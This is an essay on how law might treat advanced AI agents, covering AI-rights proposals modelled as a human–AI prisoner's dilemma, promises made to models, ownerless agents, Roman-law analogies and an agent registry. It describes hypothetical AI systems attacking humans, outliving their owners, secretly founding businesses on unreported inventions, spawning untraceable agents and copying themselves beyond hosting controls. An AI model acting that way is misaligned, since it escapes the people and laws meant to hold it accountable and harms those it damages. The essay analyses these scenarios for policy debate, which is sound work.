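In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems rights in order to protect people. They consider future systems that are very capable and want things that people do not want. Each side then has a reason to disable the other first. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, illustrated here with invented numbers. The first figure in each cell is the humans' payoff, and the second is the AI's.

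| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets 1 more by attacking than by keeping the peace, whatever the other side does. So both sides attack and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had kept the peace.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let the AI own property, make contracts and sue people who harm it, so that the two sides can trade. If peaceful trade is worth an extra 2 to each side, each gets 5 from peace, more than the 4 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, getting 1 instead of 0, so peace also depends on each side having some reason to trust the other.

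Trade of this kind requires promises that the AI can enforce. Virginia's courts would not enforce Sawney's bargain for his freedom, and a slave who knew this had little reason to rely on a similar promise. In a small 2025 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered payments to Anthropic's model Claude and kept their promise by donating to a charity it chose. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* suggests that an AI that could hold assets in its own name would have a more reliable incentive. Such an AI would also have assets that a court could take away.

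The result depends on the payoffs, though. If a much more capable AI could get 8 by attacking, it would still attack even if trade raised the value of peace to 5. The AI also has to want things that money can buy. And the rights would be worth little if a company still owned the AI, because the company could take whatever the AI earned, as a Roman master could take back a peculium. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would therefore require developers to give up much of what ownership now includes, and those who have spent billions on their models are unlikely to agree readily.

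### Agents with no owner

Proposals that make the owner pay do not work if nobody can find an owner. *A Pragmatic View* describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Other owners might hide behind shell companies or anonymous payments. Roman victims of a runaway slave had a similar problem, because they could not sue his owner.

*A Pragmatic View* notes that courts treated escaped slaves as something close to persons in order to hold them responsible. It would likewise let courts impose sanctions directly on an ownerless agent, as they do when they arrest a ship. But a court can do this without making the agent a person. The defendant in the 1828 US Supreme Court case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* was the wine, which nobody supposed had rights or duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that suing a thing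 is a way of reaching property whose owner is absent or unknown. A court could seize an agent's account on the same basis.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, thinks it would be better to find the agent a new owner. He is particularly worried about tax, because an ownerless program that prepares tax returns could avoid paying tax itself and undercut every competitor that pays. Making the program a legal person would not help, he argues, because it could create untraceable agents of its own and secretly collect their earnings.

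If somebody can trace the agent, Fagan would apply *accession*, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. He imagines a company, Parent, whose AI looks for gaps between existing patents. The AI is told to make a profit, so it sets up its own business and sells medical software based on inventions it has not reported. American law would probably not let the business last, since a corporation needs human directors. If it did, Fagan would give the business to Parent and could hold Parent strictly liable for what the business does. Slave owners used the same rule to claim the children of enslaved women, a wrong that has no parallel in software unless software has interests.

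Gaius wrote that wild animals and other things without an owner belong to whoever takes them first, and Fagan applies this rule to AI agents that nobody can trace. An agent on a company's private server would go to that company, while one running on a large cloud service would go to the first person to gain control of it. If an agent was not worth catching, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

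Fagan's rule gives the agent an owner from then on, but doesn't settle what happens to the claims of people the agent has already harmed. Suppose an ownerless agent is worth 30,000 to a finder and has done 100,000 of damage. If the old claims follow the agent, as a claim for theft followed the slave Stichus to his new owner Seius, the finder takes on debts of 100,000 to gain 30,000, and nobody will want the agent. If the old claims lapse, the finder keeps the 30,000 and the victims get nothing. A court could instead sell the agent, pay the finder a bounty and divide the rest among the victims, but they would still be at least 70,000 short.

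*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent public registry that would keep AI agents from becoming ownerless by tying each one to an identified person or company. Software would check each of the agent's acts against its legal instructions before allowing it, and businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The paper leaves open whether AI agents might one day be persons themselves. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts because there is no agreed standard for who is liable when one goes wrong.

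A registry would hinder an ownerless agent that needed a bank, but it would do less to stop one that took cryptocurrency from customers who did not check whether it was registered. The paper acknowledges that its scheme works better as more businesses join, and it cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. If they can, an unregistered agent may still be able to run elsewhere after a hosting company refuses it.
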